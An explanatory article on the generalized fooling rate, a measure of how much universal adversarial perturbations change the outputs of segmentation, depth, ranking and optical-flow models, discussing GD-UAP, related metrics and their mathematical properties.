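# Generalized fooling rate: measuring adversarial success when a model's output is not a label

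## Fooling rate for classifiers and the outputs it cannot score

Generalized fooling rate (GFR) measures how far a small, deliberate change to a model's input moves the model's output. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) proposed it in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* for vision models whose output is something other than a single label, such as a map of distances. They used a task's existing evaluation metric to compare the outputs before and after the change, then divided the lost agreement by the metric's range. GFR grew out of the older fooling rate, which counts how many labels an attack changes. The fooling rate is simple and works well for classifiers, but it does not work for richer outputs.

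### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to change the model's output. For an image, it is a grid of small positive and negative numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Many attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every image, but a universal perturbation is a single grid that the attacker computes once and adds to every image.

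Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that universal perturbations exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that does, adds it to the perturbation, and brings the total back within a size limit. It stops once the perturbation changes a chosen share of the labels.

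The size limit is essential because an attacker without one could paste a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog. Two kinds of limit are common. A max-norm limit caps the change to any single colour value, while a Euclidean-norm limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, treated as one vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a max-norm limit of 10 and a Euclidean-norm limit of 2,000, each about 4% of the corresponding average norm of their images (about 250 and 50,000). Recent work on segmentation, including *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), often uses a max-norm limit of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale.

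Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. A common black-box method is to compute a perturbation on one network and try it on another.

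### Counting changed labels

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, v for the perturbation and m for the number of images. Then

fooling rate = (1/m) × Σ 1[k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ)]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs, the attacker adds the same perturbation to all of them, and 630 labels come out different. The fooling rate is 63%. Both labels in the comparison come from the model, so the correct answer plays no part. Some attacks do have a goal that depends on the correct answer: in *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar target recognition, the aim is an output that differs from the target object's true class.

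Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the rate on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With the limit at 10, the rates ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. Those networks are long out of date, but *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) still reports results against classifiers as a misclassification rate.

A fooling rate of 80% or 90% is alarming because ordinary noise changes far fewer labels. On the network CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random vectors of length 2,000 changed only 10% of the labels, while their universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%. Mopuri and colleagues tested six classifiers with noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, which changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of the labels. The fooling rate therefore distinguishes real attacks from harmless noise, as a measure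 of attack success should.

Labels hold up well under noise because a classifier computes a number for each category and reports only the category with the highest. Noise moves all of these numbers a little, but the label changes only if another category overtakes the leader. Mopuri and colleagues found that noise shifted the values entering the last layer of the network VGG-16 by a relative 0.0006 and changed 8.62% of the labels. An optimised perturbation shifted the same values by a relative 1.142 and changed 63.08% of the labels. Reducing many numbers to one label discards most small movements, so the fooling rate can use a crude test of whether the label is the same or different.

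### Outputs that almost always change

Attackers soon moved beyond classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), describes universal perturbations against segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval. A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or person. A depth model gives every pixel a distance from the camera. A retrieval or ranking model returns a list with the items it scores as most relevant first.

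The obvious extension of the fooling rate, which keeps the formula and reads k(x) as the whole output, is useless for segmentation maps because it counts an attack as successful whenever the new output differs at all from the old one. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels, so each map holds 524,288 class labels. An attack that changed one label would count as a success even though 99.9998% of the map stayed the same.

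Suppose that harmless noise flips each pixel's class with a chance of one in 100,000, independently of its neighbours. That is about five pixels per map, which nobody would notice. The chance that no pixel flips is then about 0.5%, so the strict count gives the noise a fooling rate of 99.5%. Real flips are not independent (they probably gather along the edges of objects), so the chance of an untouched map is somewhat higher than 0.5%. But one in 100,000 is a very low guess. When Mopuri and colleagues added noise to the inputs of four segmentation models, the models' scores against the ground truth (the annotators' maps) fell by between 0.49 and 1.52 points out of 100. Even this small drop requires far more than five changed pixels per map.

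In the same experiments, an optimised perturbation lowered the score of one of those models, FCN-Alex, from 46.21 points to 8.03, while the noise lowered it only to 45.72. A strict count would give both a fooling rate close to 100%.

Metzen and colleagues reported the results of their two attacks as shares of pixels, because both attacks change the output map, but so does a single stray pixel. The first perturbation forced the model to return the same fixed street map whatever the camera saw, and at a size limit of 10 it got 91.0% of the pixels to match that map. The second was meant to erase pedestrians and leave everything else unchanged. It gave a new class to 92% of the pixels that the model had labelled as pedestrian, and 86% of the remaining pixels kept their class. Changing a large number of pixels would be a failure for this second attack, because a person watching the output might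 notice.

Counting changed pixels is sensible for segmentation, where each pixel has a label that either changes or stays the same. It doesn't help with depth models, which output a real number for each pixel and have no final step that discards small changes. Under a strict count, a pixel has changed even if its predicted depth moves only from 12.000 to 12.001 metres. Almost any noise changes almost every pixel at least this strictly, so the fooling rate is near 100% whether one counts maps or pixels. Yet the noise barely affects the usual measures of quality. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues on a depth model called Monodepth, it raised the average relative error from 0.133 to 0.1339.

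One could add a tolerance and count a pixel as changed only if its distance moves by a factor of 1.25 or more. The wall at 12 metres could then drift anywhere between 9.6 and 15 metres without counting, so the choice of tolerance determines which errors are ignored. This removes trivial changes, but a wall that moves to 16 metres counts the same as one that moves to 80 metres.

Ordered lists have the same weakness. If a search engine returns 100 documents and noise swaps the 87th with the 88th, the list is no longer identical, but someone who reads only the first ten results would see no difference. *One Word is Enough* (2026), a paper on attacks against text ranking, uses a narrower test that counts an attack as successful if the altered document rises in the list. Under that test, a climb from 57th place to 56th counts the same as a climb from 57th to 11th. The paper also reports the average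 number of places gained, which distinguishes small climbs from large ones.

### Scores, errors and upper limits

So a useful measure has to reflect how much the output changed. Each of these tasks already has metrics that measure how much two outputs differ, because researchers need to compare a model's output with the ground truth.

For segmentation, the usual choice is mean IoU (intersection over union), which divides the number of pixels that both maps assign to a class by the number that either map assigns to it, then averages over the classes. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) measures its attacks only by mean IoU. For depth, *OpenDepth* (2026) reports two metrics. Threshold accuracy is the share of pixels whose two depth values differ by less than a factor of 1.25. Absolute relative error is the average gap between predicted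 and true distance, as a fraction of the true distance. For rankings, *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) uses NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the relevance of the first ten items, with less weight on lower positions, and divides by the highest total that any ordering could reach.

Mean IoU, threshold accuracy and NDCG@10 are scores, so higher is better for the model and an attacker tries to lower them. Absolute relative error is an error, so lower is better and an attacker tries to raise it. *PureCLIP-Depth* (2026) reports both kinds, as depth papers commonly do. In Mopuri and colleagues' results, one perturbation raised Monodepth's relative error from 0.133 to 0.319 and lowered its threshold accuracy from 0.829 to 0.460. Both changes reflect the same damage, so a formula that subtracts one value from another must account for whether the metric is a score or an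 error.

| Output | Common metric | Better when | Lowest and highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class per pixel | Mean IoU | Higher | 0 to 1 |
| Distance per pixel | Threshold accuracy | Higher | 0 to 1 |
| Distance per pixel | Absolute relative error | Lower | 0, no upper limit |
| Distance per pixel | Root mean square error | Lower | 0, no upper limit |
| Ordered list | NDCG@10 | Higher | 0 to 1 |

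Whether a metric has an upper limit, shown in the last column, matters as much as its direction. A score between 0 and 1 has a worst possible value, so we can measure how far an attack has pushed the score towards it. This isn't possible for an error with no upper limit, such as relative error. If an object is 10 metres away and the model puts it at 80 metres, the relative error for that pixel is 7, and at 800 metres it is 79. If the model puts the object too close, the error can't exceed 1, because distances can't be negative. Root mean square error (the square root of the average squared gap) is also measured in units of length, so the same error can be written as 5 metres or 5,000 millimetres.

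*Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (Wu, Nugent and colleagues, 2025) treats these as standing problems of the field. The distances in a single scene may have no upper bound (the paper's example is an ocean that runs to the horizon), some metrics stop rising once the damage is large, and the size of a metric's response depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Researchers also disagree on which metrics to use, and two papers may each report five to seven with none in common.

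Researchers can still measure robustness within one task. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) varies a three-dimensional scene and compares depth models by their average error over the variants and by how much that error fluctuates. This works because every model is scored with the same metric. Across tasks, there is no common scale for comparing the damage done by a perturbation that changes 63% of a classifier's labels, one that lowers a segmentation model's mean IoU by 38 points, and one that adds 0.186 to a depth model's relative error. Mopuri and colleagues wanted to run one method of attack against all three kinds of model, so they needed a way to convert a degree of change, measured with each task's own metric, into a number comparable to a classifier's fooling rate.

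## How generalized fooling rate is defined

Mopuri and colleagues got their common scale by changing what a task's usual metric compares. In GFR, the model's own output on the clean input takes the place of the ground truth, and the result is the share of the possible agreement that the perturbation destroys:

GFR(M) = (R − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ)) / R

Here δ is the perturbation, written as v in the formula for the fooling rate. The clean prediction ŷ is the model's output on the unperturbed input, and ŷ_δ is its output on the same input with δ added. M is the task's performance metric, which takes two outputs and returns a number between 0 and R.

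R is 1 when the metric runs from 0 to 1, and 100 when it is given in percentage points. A mean IoU of 0.4 and a mean IoU of 40 points therefore both give a GFR of 60%.

### Computing it

A researcher runs the model on every clean input and stores the outputs. She then adds the perturbation to each input, runs the model again, and uses M to score the second set of outputs as predictions, with the first set as the reference. Finally, she subtracts this score from R and divides the result by R. Running the procedure with a perturbation of zeros is a quick test of the code, because a deterministic model then returns the same outputs twice and GFR should be exactly 0%.

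The formula has no sum over images, so it doesn't specify where to average. The choice makes no difference if M is an average of per-image scores, because the mean of the per-image GFRs equals the GFR of the mean score. It does matter for metrics that pool counts over the dataset. For example, suppose there are two images and a single class, "road". In the first image, the clean and perturbed maps agree on 90 of the 100 pixels that either labels as road, and in the second on 1 of 10. Averaging the two ratios gives an IoU of 0.5 and a GFR of 50%. Pooling the pixels gives 91 out of 110, an IoU of 0.83 and a GFR of 17%. Both are legitimate ways to compute IoU, so a paper that reports a GFR should state which one it used.

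### The classifier's fooling rate as a special case

For classifiers the usual metric is Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is the correct one. Mopuri and colleagues arrived at GFR by treating the clean labels as if they were the ground truth and the labels on perturbed images as predictions. Top-1 accuracy is then the share of images that keep their label:

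Top-1(ŷ_δ, ŷ) = (1/m) × Σ 1[k(xᵢ + δ) = k(xᵢ)] = 1 − fooling rate

With R = 1, GFR(Top-1) = 1 − Top-1(ŷ_δ, ŷ), which is the fooling rate. For example, the perturbation that changed 63.08% of VGG-16's labels left 18,460 of the 50,000 validation labels unchanged. The Top-1 accuracy against the clean labels is therefore 0.3692, and the GFR is 1 − 0.3692, or 63.08%.

GFR(Top-1) equals the fooling rate only as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined it. *SAIPAS* uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack changes 630 labels, 400 of which were correct. GFR(Top-1) is 63%, but the fooling rate as *SAIPAS* defines it is 400/700, or 57%.

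### What the metric has to satisfy

Mopuri and colleagues state that M ranges from 0 to R. They also write that GFR is 0% when the output does not change, but this is true only under further, unstated conditions.

M must give higher scores to more similar outputs. If M were an error metric, two identical outputs would score 0, and a perturbation that did nothing would get a GFR of (R − 0)/R, or 100%. Many error metrics also have no upper limit, so there would be no R to divide by. M's lower limit should also be 0. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, so an attack that completely reversed the output would get a GFR of (1 − (−1))/1, or 200%.

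M must also equal R when the two outputs are identical. With mean IoU, this can fail if the software mishandles classes that are absent from both maps. The segmentation models that Mopuri and colleagues attacked choose among 21 classes, and a typical photograph contains only a few of them. For a class that neither map contains, IoU is 0 divided by 0, so the software should leave that class out of the mean. If it counts absent classes as 0 instead, a map with three classes has a mean IoU of 3/21 with itself, which gives a GFR of 86% without any attack.

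The order of the two arguments also matters if M is asymmetric. Top-1 accuracy, pixel accuracy and IoU stay the same when the two outputs are swapped. Top-5 accuracy can change, because it checks whether a single correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels. To use it in GFR, one has to reduce the clean prediction to its top label, which serves as the ground truth. Suppose the model's top five labels, in order, are cat, dog, fox, wolf and lynx for the clean image, and dog, wolf, fox, lynx and car for the perturbed image. Cat is not in the second list, so the image counts as fully changed. With the arguments reversed, the image would count as unchanged, because dog, the new top label, is in the first list.

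The formula uses the perturbed output as the prediction and the clean output as the ground truth. Swapping them produces a different measure, and with an asymmetric metric the two can give completely different values, as they do for this image.

### The GD-UAP attack

Mopuri and colleagues call their attack GD-UAP (generalizable data-free universal adversarial perturbation). It optimizes the perturbation so that the layers inside the network respond to it as strongly as possible. They expect this to drown out whatever the network would normally extract from the image. The attack doesn't use labels or the boundaries between categories.

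The attacker needs a copy of the trained network, whose parameters stay fixed throughout. She starts from random noise between −10 and 10 and feeds it to the network as if it were an image. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on to the next layer. The attacker measures the length of this list as a vector at K chosen layers (mostly the convolutional ones, which extract features from the image) and adjusts the perturbation to minimise

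Loss = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖ × ‖l₂(δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖ )

where ‖lᵢ(δ)‖ is the length of the activations at layer i. The minus sign means that a lower loss corresponds to stronger activations.

Mopuri and colleagues found that multiplying the lengths gave stronger perturbations than adding them. With a sum, the attacker would concentrate on the layers that are already strong. Suppose one layer's activations have length 100 and another's have length 1. Raising the first to 110 adds 10 to the sum, while raising the second to 2 adds only 1. But the first change increases the product by a tenth and the second doubles it, so an attacker maximizing the product can't neglect the weak layer.

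After each step, the attacker clips the perturbation's values to the range from −10 to 10. More and more of them get stuck at the limits, where further steps in the same direction have no effect. Once the share of stuck values has almost stopped growing, she halves the whole perturbation and continues from there.

At intervals the attacker also tests the perturbation on 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset, and she keeps the version that fools the network most often. For the depth models, which were trained on street scenes from KITTI, the test images were photographs of places from Places-205. "Data-free" therefore means that the attacker uses none of the target model's training data. She still uses some other images, but only to decide when to stop.

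Mopuri and colleagues tested on VGG-16 whether a strong response to the perturbation alone carries over when the perturbation is added to a photograph. The change it caused in the network's response to real images was strongly correlated with, though not equal to, the response to the perturbation alone. The relative change also grew from layer to layer, so a disturbance too faint to see in the image was large by the end of the network.

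The attack comes in variants that differ in what the attacker adds to the perturbation while optimising it:

- **No data.** The network receives the perturbation alone, with values between −10 and 10. During the actual attack, the perturbation has to compete with image values of up to 255.
- **Range prior.** The attacker adds random noise with the same average as the training images and a spread that keeps 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. She draws new noise at every step. This requires two facts about the training images but none of the images themselves.
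- **Data prior.** The attacker adds real training images. The loss stays the same, and she still uses no labels.

For segmentation, the data prior has two versions. The first is the full training set of 10,582 images, in which 65.4% of the pixels are background. Perturbations optimised on this set did comparatively little damage to the other 20 classes, so Mopuri and colleagues made a second set of 2,833 images, each less than half background, which they call "data with less BG".

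The table gives fooling rates in percent for four classifiers on the ImageNet validation images. The last column gives the rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for their attack, which they computed from 10,000 training images. All perturbations have a max-norm limit of 10.

| Network | Random noise | No data | Range prior | Data prior | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 | 93.3 |
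| GoogLeNet | 10.29 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8.62 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99 | 29.78 | 37.3 | 66.68 | 84.0 |

### A lower bound on vulnerability

ResNet-152 looks far more robust than CaffeNet in the no-data results, mostly because the attack is weak. The no-data attack has a fooling rate of about 30% on ResNet-152 and 85% on CaffeNet, but the 2016 attack changes 84% of ResNet-152's labels within the same size limit.

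GFR has the same limitation, because it measures one perturbation on one model and one set of inputs. The model's vulnerability depends on the worst perturbation within the size limit, which in practice nobody knows. Any perturbation an attacker finds scores at most as high as the worst one, so a measured GFR is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A GFR of 80% proves that a perturbation of that size can do at least that much damage on those inputs, but a GFR of 10% may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

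Chaubey and colleagues formalize this idea in terms of loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A model's universal risk is the highest average loss that any single perturbation from an allowed set can cause. Its adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker can choose a perturbation separately for each input. Adversarial risk is always at least as high as universal risk, because the attacker can choose the same perturbation every time. The same argument applies to any GFR that averages per-image scores. The best universal perturbation scores at least as high as the one being tested, and the best image-by-image attack scores at least as high as the best universal perturbation.

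Full access to a network improves an attacker's chances but doesn't guarantee that she finds the strongest perturbation. Mopuri and colleagues write that white-box attacks give the upper bound on achievable fooling, but their own results contradict this. With the range prior, the perturbation they computed on ResNet-152 changed 37.3% of that network's labels, while the one they computed on VGG-F, a much smaller network, changed 40.72% of them.

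The 2016 attack also doesn't search for the strongest perturbation, because it stops once it reaches its target fooling rate. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and reran the attack, they got quite different perturbations for the same network. The choice of images matters even more. On GoogLeNet, the attack reached a fooling rate of 78.9% with 10,000 ImageNet images, but only 28.17% when Mopuri and colleagues used 10,000 images from Places-205.

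Attacks have also improved since 2018. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) names two newer methods, AT-UAP and TRM-UAP, as the state of the art among data-free attacks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports slightly better results than TRM-UAP. Its perturbations computed on GoogLeNet changed an average of 70.1% of the labels on other networks, against 69.6% for TRM-UAP. GD-UAP's GoogLeNet perturbation, with the range prior, had changed far fewer, between 34.56% and 46.09%, though the comparison is loose because the sets of networks differ somewhat.

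This matters for anyone who reuses old perturbations. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, in *Code for the paper Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, released their finished perturbations with evaluation code for classification, segmentation and depth. Researchers can easily add one of these perturbations to a newer model's inputs and compute a GFR. A high GFR would be informative, but a low one would be very weak evidence that the model is robust, since nobody optimised the perturbation against that model.

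The same goes for a model retrained as a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images containing their perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, still far above the rate random noise achieves.

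## Why the perturbed output is compared with the clean prediction

Mopuri and colleagues left the ground truth out of the formula for GFR because they take fooling to mean a change in the model's output, whether or not the original output was correct. Their example is a model that performs poorly but barely reacts to attacks. Its score against the ground truth is low after an attack, which makes the attack look successful, but the score was about as low before. GFR compares the outputs before and after the attack, so this model gets a value near 0%.

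This is a good argument against judging an attack by the post-attack score alone, but it doesn't rule out the simple alternative of scoring the model against the ground truth before and after the attack and reporting the drop. A stable but inaccurate model would also have a drop near zero. GFR and the drop differ when an output changes without getting much worse, and even random noise has this effect on segmentation models.

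### Constant outputs and corrected errors

A model that returns the same output for every input has a GFR of 0% under every attack. Mopuri and colleagues include such a model in their depth results as a reference point. It always predicts the average depth of the training set. Its threshold accuracy is 0.638, well above the 0.460 that Monodepth reaches under one of their perturbations. It would still be useless in a car, because it gives the same distances whether the road ahead is empty or blocked. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) also remark that a model with a constant output is robust but inaccurate, in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth from video. A low GFR therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

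GFR also counts corrections as fooling. If a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, and the perturbation changes the label to husky, the fooling rate goes up. The effect can be large for an inaccurate model. FCN-Alex, the weakest of the four segmentation models that Mopuri and colleagues attacked, has a mean IoU of 46.21 points against the ground truth. A perturbation that corrected all its errors would make the perturbed maps identical to the ground truth. Their mean IoU with the clean predictions would then be 46.21, since IoU doesn't depend on the order of the two maps, and GFR would be 53.79%.

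### Random noise on segmentation models

No real perturbation corrects everything, but random noise comes surprisingly close to doing no net harm while changing a good deal of the output. Mopuri and colleagues measured both effects on 736 validation images:

| Model | Clean mean IoU | Mean IoU with noise | Drop | GFR(mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 46.21 | 45.72 | 0.49 | 14.29% |
| DL-VGG | 62.10 | 61.13 | 0.97 | 10.66% |
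| FCN-8s-VGG | 65.49 | 64.34 | 1.15 | 9.24% |
| DL-RN101 | 74.94 | 73.42 | 1.52 | 8.8% |

For FCN-Alex, GFR is 29 times the drop. The two measures also rank the models in exactly opposite orders, so they disagree about which model copes best with noise. FCN-Alex has the highest GFR but the smallest drop, and the reverse is true of DL-RN101.

Pixel accuracy makes the reason easy to see, because each changed pixel falls into one of three groups. Let s be the share of all pixels that the perturbation spoils (right before, wrong after), f the share that it fixes, and o the share that go from one wrong class to another. Then

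GFR(pixel accuracy) = s + f + o

drop in pixel accuracy = s − f

Suppose a model labels 600 of 1,000 pixels correctly. Noise spoils 30 pixels, fixes 25 and moves 45 from one wrong class to another. GFR is 10%, but accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.5%. The gap between GFR and the drop in accuracy is always 2f + o, where f is the share of pixels fixed and o is the share moved between wrong classes. Both come from pixels that the model had got wrong. A less accurate model has more of these pixels, so more of its predictions can change without lowering accuracy.

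Mean IoU can't be broken down this exactly, and the published figures don't show how many of FCN-Alex's changes corrected errors and how many replaced one error with another. But its mean IoU fell so little that the changed parts of its maps must on balance have been about as wrong before the noise as after it. Inaccurate models' predictions may also change more because they have more pixels where two classes are nearly tied, though four models are too few to establish that.

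Noise is therefore a useful baseline for GFR. An attack with a GFR of 14% on FCN-Alex would do no better than unoptimised noise, while the same GFR on DL-RN101 would at least be above the noise level.

### When GFR limits the loss of performance

In every row of the table the drop is smaller than GFR. This is guaranteed for some metrics. Take a metric with R = 1, write y for the ground truth, and let D = 1 − M be the disagreement between two outputs. Suppose D obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one output to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

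D(ŷ_δ, y) ≤ D(ŷ_δ, ŷ) + D(ŷ, y)

Replacing each D with 1 − M and rearranging gives

M(ŷ, y) − M(ŷ_δ, y) ≤ 1 − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ) = GFR(M)

The drop in performance can't exceed the GFR. If a perturbation has a GFR of 5%, it can't have lowered the model's performance by more than 5 points out of 100 on the inputs where the GFR was measured, even if nobody knows the ground truth.

Label disagreement obeys the triangle inequality. If the perturbed prediction differs from the true label, the clean prediction must differ from at least one of them. The inequality still holds after averaging over images or pixels, so it covers Top-1 accuracy and pixel accuracy.

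For IoU, the disagreement on a single class is 1 − IoU, known as the Jaccard distance, which also obeys the inequality. If all the pixels are shuffled into a random order, the first pixel that either map labels as road is equally likely to be any of the pixels that at least one map labels as road. The two maps have the same first road pixel when both label that pixel as road, which happens with probability equal to their IoU for road. The Jaccard distance is therefore the probability that their first road pixels differ, so the argument about labels applies again.

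The bound also holds for mean IoU if all three comparisons average over the same classes. Some software might average only over the classes in the reference map, and then the bound can fail. For example, a true map might have 80 road pixels and 20 car pixels. The clean prediction mislabels 20 of the road pixels as pavement, and the perturbation changes the predicted label of every car pixel to road. Against the ground truth, averaged over road and car, mean IoU falls from 0.875 to 0.30, a drop of 57.5 points. Against the clean prediction, the average also includes the unchanged pavement, so GFR is only 41.7%. With all three classes in every average, the drop is 38.3 points and the bound holds. Pooling the pixels of a large dataset usually avoids the problem, because every class then occurs in every set of maps.

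The triangle inequality also limits how far GFR can exceed the drop:

GFR(M) ≤ drop + 2 × (1 − M(ŷ, y))

The last bracket is the model's error on clean inputs. For a model with 99% accuracy, GFR and the drop can't differ by more than two percentage points, so the choice of reference hardly matters. For FCN-Alex, the bracket is 0.54, and the limit on the difference is useless because it allows any GFR up to 100%.

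Threshold accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose a wall is 10 metres away, the clean prediction is 12 metres and the perturbed prediction is 14. The clean prediction counts as correct because 12/10 is 1.2, which is below the threshold of 1.25. The perturbed prediction counts as unchanged because 14/12 is about 1.17, but it is wrong because 14/10 is 1.4. If every pixel behaved like this, GFR would be 0% while threshold accuracy against the ground truth fell from 100% to 0%.

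The metric treats any factor below 1.25 as no difference, and two such factors can multiply to almost 1.5625. A correct pixel can therefore become wrong even though GFR counts it as unchanged, but it will still be within a factor of 1.5625 of the true distance. Such failures may be rare in practice. For all eight combinations of depth model and perturbation that Mopuri and colleagues report, including random noise, threshold accuracy fell by less than GFR.

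### Counting only inputs that the model got right

The fooling rate in *SAIPAS* instead leaves existing errors out of the count, so corrections and changes from one wrong label to another don't count as fooling. In the notation used for pixels, that rate is s divided by the clean accuracy.

Counting only correctly classified images makes almost no difference for the radar models in *SAIPAS*, because their test accuracies run from 98.8% to 99.7%. The main target, AConvNet, has an accuracy of 99.6%, and the attack's average fooling rate is 69.1%. If AConvNet was equally accurate on the attacked images before the attack, the attack changed a correct label on about 68.8% of them, and a wrong label on at most another 0.4%. An ordinary fooling rate, which counts every changed label, would be between 68.8% and 69.2%.

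The two rates can differ widely when the model is weak. Suppose a classifier is right on 40% of its inputs, and an attack changes a quarter of the correct labels and three quarters of the wrong ones. The restricted rate is 25%, but the ordinary fooling rate is 55%. The restricted rate is better for someone worried about new errors, but it does not measure how unstable the model is on the other 60% of its inputs. It also makes models harder to compare, because each is tested on a different set of inputs. A weak model may get only the easy inputs right, and these may also be the hardest to attack.

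The restriction also requires outputs that are clearly right or wrong. One could apply it to each pixel of a segmentation map, but a ranking of 100 documents is rarely right or wrong as a whole.

### Measuring without annotations

Both the drop and the restricted fooling rate require the correct answer for every input. For segmentation, someone has to mark the class of every pixel, and for depth, a sensor has to record the distances. GFR needs only the model and some inputs, so researchers can compute it on images without annotations for the task.

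Mopuri and colleagues rely on this comparison when they test a GD-UAP perturbation on unrelated images. They used ImageNet photographs for the segmentation models and Places-205 photographs for the depth models. The ImageNet photographs have category labels but no class for each pixel, and the Places-205 photographs have no distances. The researchers therefore couldn't score the outputs against a ground truth, but they could measure how much the perturbation changed the outputs.

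*RobustSpring* builds on Spring, a set of computer-generated video scenes whose publishers withhold the true motion for the test frames. Oei and colleagues could still measure robustness on those frames because they only had to compare a model's clean and perturbed predictions.

GFR needs a clean version of each input. Testers can get one for an attacker's perturbation by leaving the perturbation out, but they can't use GFR to measure the effect of damage that was already in the picture. Oei and colleagues wanted to check their results on the noisiest tenth of the real street images in KITTI, which had no clean copies, so they used the ground truth instead to compare the models' errors on those images with their errors on the rest.

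### Accuracy and robustness in optical flow

Optical flow is the motion of each pixel from one video frame to the next, so a model's output is a field of arrows. Some optical flow researchers compare the perturbed output with the ground truth, and others compare it with the clean prediction. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) defines a model's adversarial robustness as the average endpoint error between its flow with and without the attack, for perturbations within a fixed size limit. Endpoint error is the length of the difference between two arrows, in pixels. It has no upper limit, so it cannot be normalized by dividing by its range. A lower average means a more robust model.

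There are two arguments for leaving out the ground truth. The first is that comparing with it measures the quality of the optical flow, which should be kept separate from robustness because improving one may harm the other. The second is that once an attacker has changed the frames, the true motion may no longer be the same, and in general nobody knows what it has become.

Measuring accuracy and robustness separately proved useful in their experiments. They attacked five models with perturbations that averaged about 0.5% of the colour range and pushed the predicted motion towards zero. RAFT and GMA, the most accurate of the five, were among the easiest to disturb, while SpyNet was the least accurate and the most robust. A measure based only on the error after the attack would have combined SpyNet's ordinary errors with the effect of the attack and hidden much of this contrast.

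Oei and colleagues found a different pattern when they replaced attacks with 20 ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and rain. The table shows four of their nine optical-flow models. All values are average endpoint errors in pixels, and the last two columns compare each model's predictions on corrupted and clean images.

| Model | Error on clean frames | Change, all corruptions | Change, Gaussian noise |
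|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 2.81 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 7.43 |
| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.22 |

Across the nine models, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more robust, though the trend was weak. SpyNet was again more robust than RAFT, especially under noise, but SEA-RAFT was both more accurate and more robust than SpyNet. Oei and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier attacks to weather, which dominates the average. In accurate models, the errors stay near each raindrop or snowflake, while in others they spread into the background. Whether accuracy and robustness conflict therefore depends on the perturbation, and finding out requires measuring them separately.

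Average endpoint error also obeys the triangle inequality, so if a model's flow changes by 2 pixels on average, its average error can't have risen by more than 2 pixels. Oei and colleagues also report the share of pixels whose flow changes by more than 1 pixel, and that measure fails in the same way as threshold accuracy. If a clean arrow is 0.8 pixels too long and noise lengthens it by another 0.8, the pixel counts as unchanged, but its error is now 1.6 pixels.

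Their measure was originally the change in the output divided by the change in the input. They dropped the denominator because they had tuned the corruptions to similar visual strength. GFR has no term for the size of the perturbation either, so two GFRs are comparable only if the attacks had the same size limit.

### Perturbations that change the correct answer

The uncertainty about the true motion in an attacked video is a case of a more general problem. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed that researchers had been using several definitions of a successful attack, which differ in what they compare the perturbed output with:

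| Definition | The attack succeeds if the perturbed output differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the clean prediction |
| Corrupted instance | the correct answer for the original input |
| Error region | the correct answer for the perturbed input |

GFR is a graded version of prediction change, and the post-attack score is a graded version of the corrupted-instance definition. All three definitions agree if the model was right on the original inputs and the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. The segmentation models plainly do not meet the first condition. The second is reasonable for a faint perturbation of a photograph, because a person would still see the same street.

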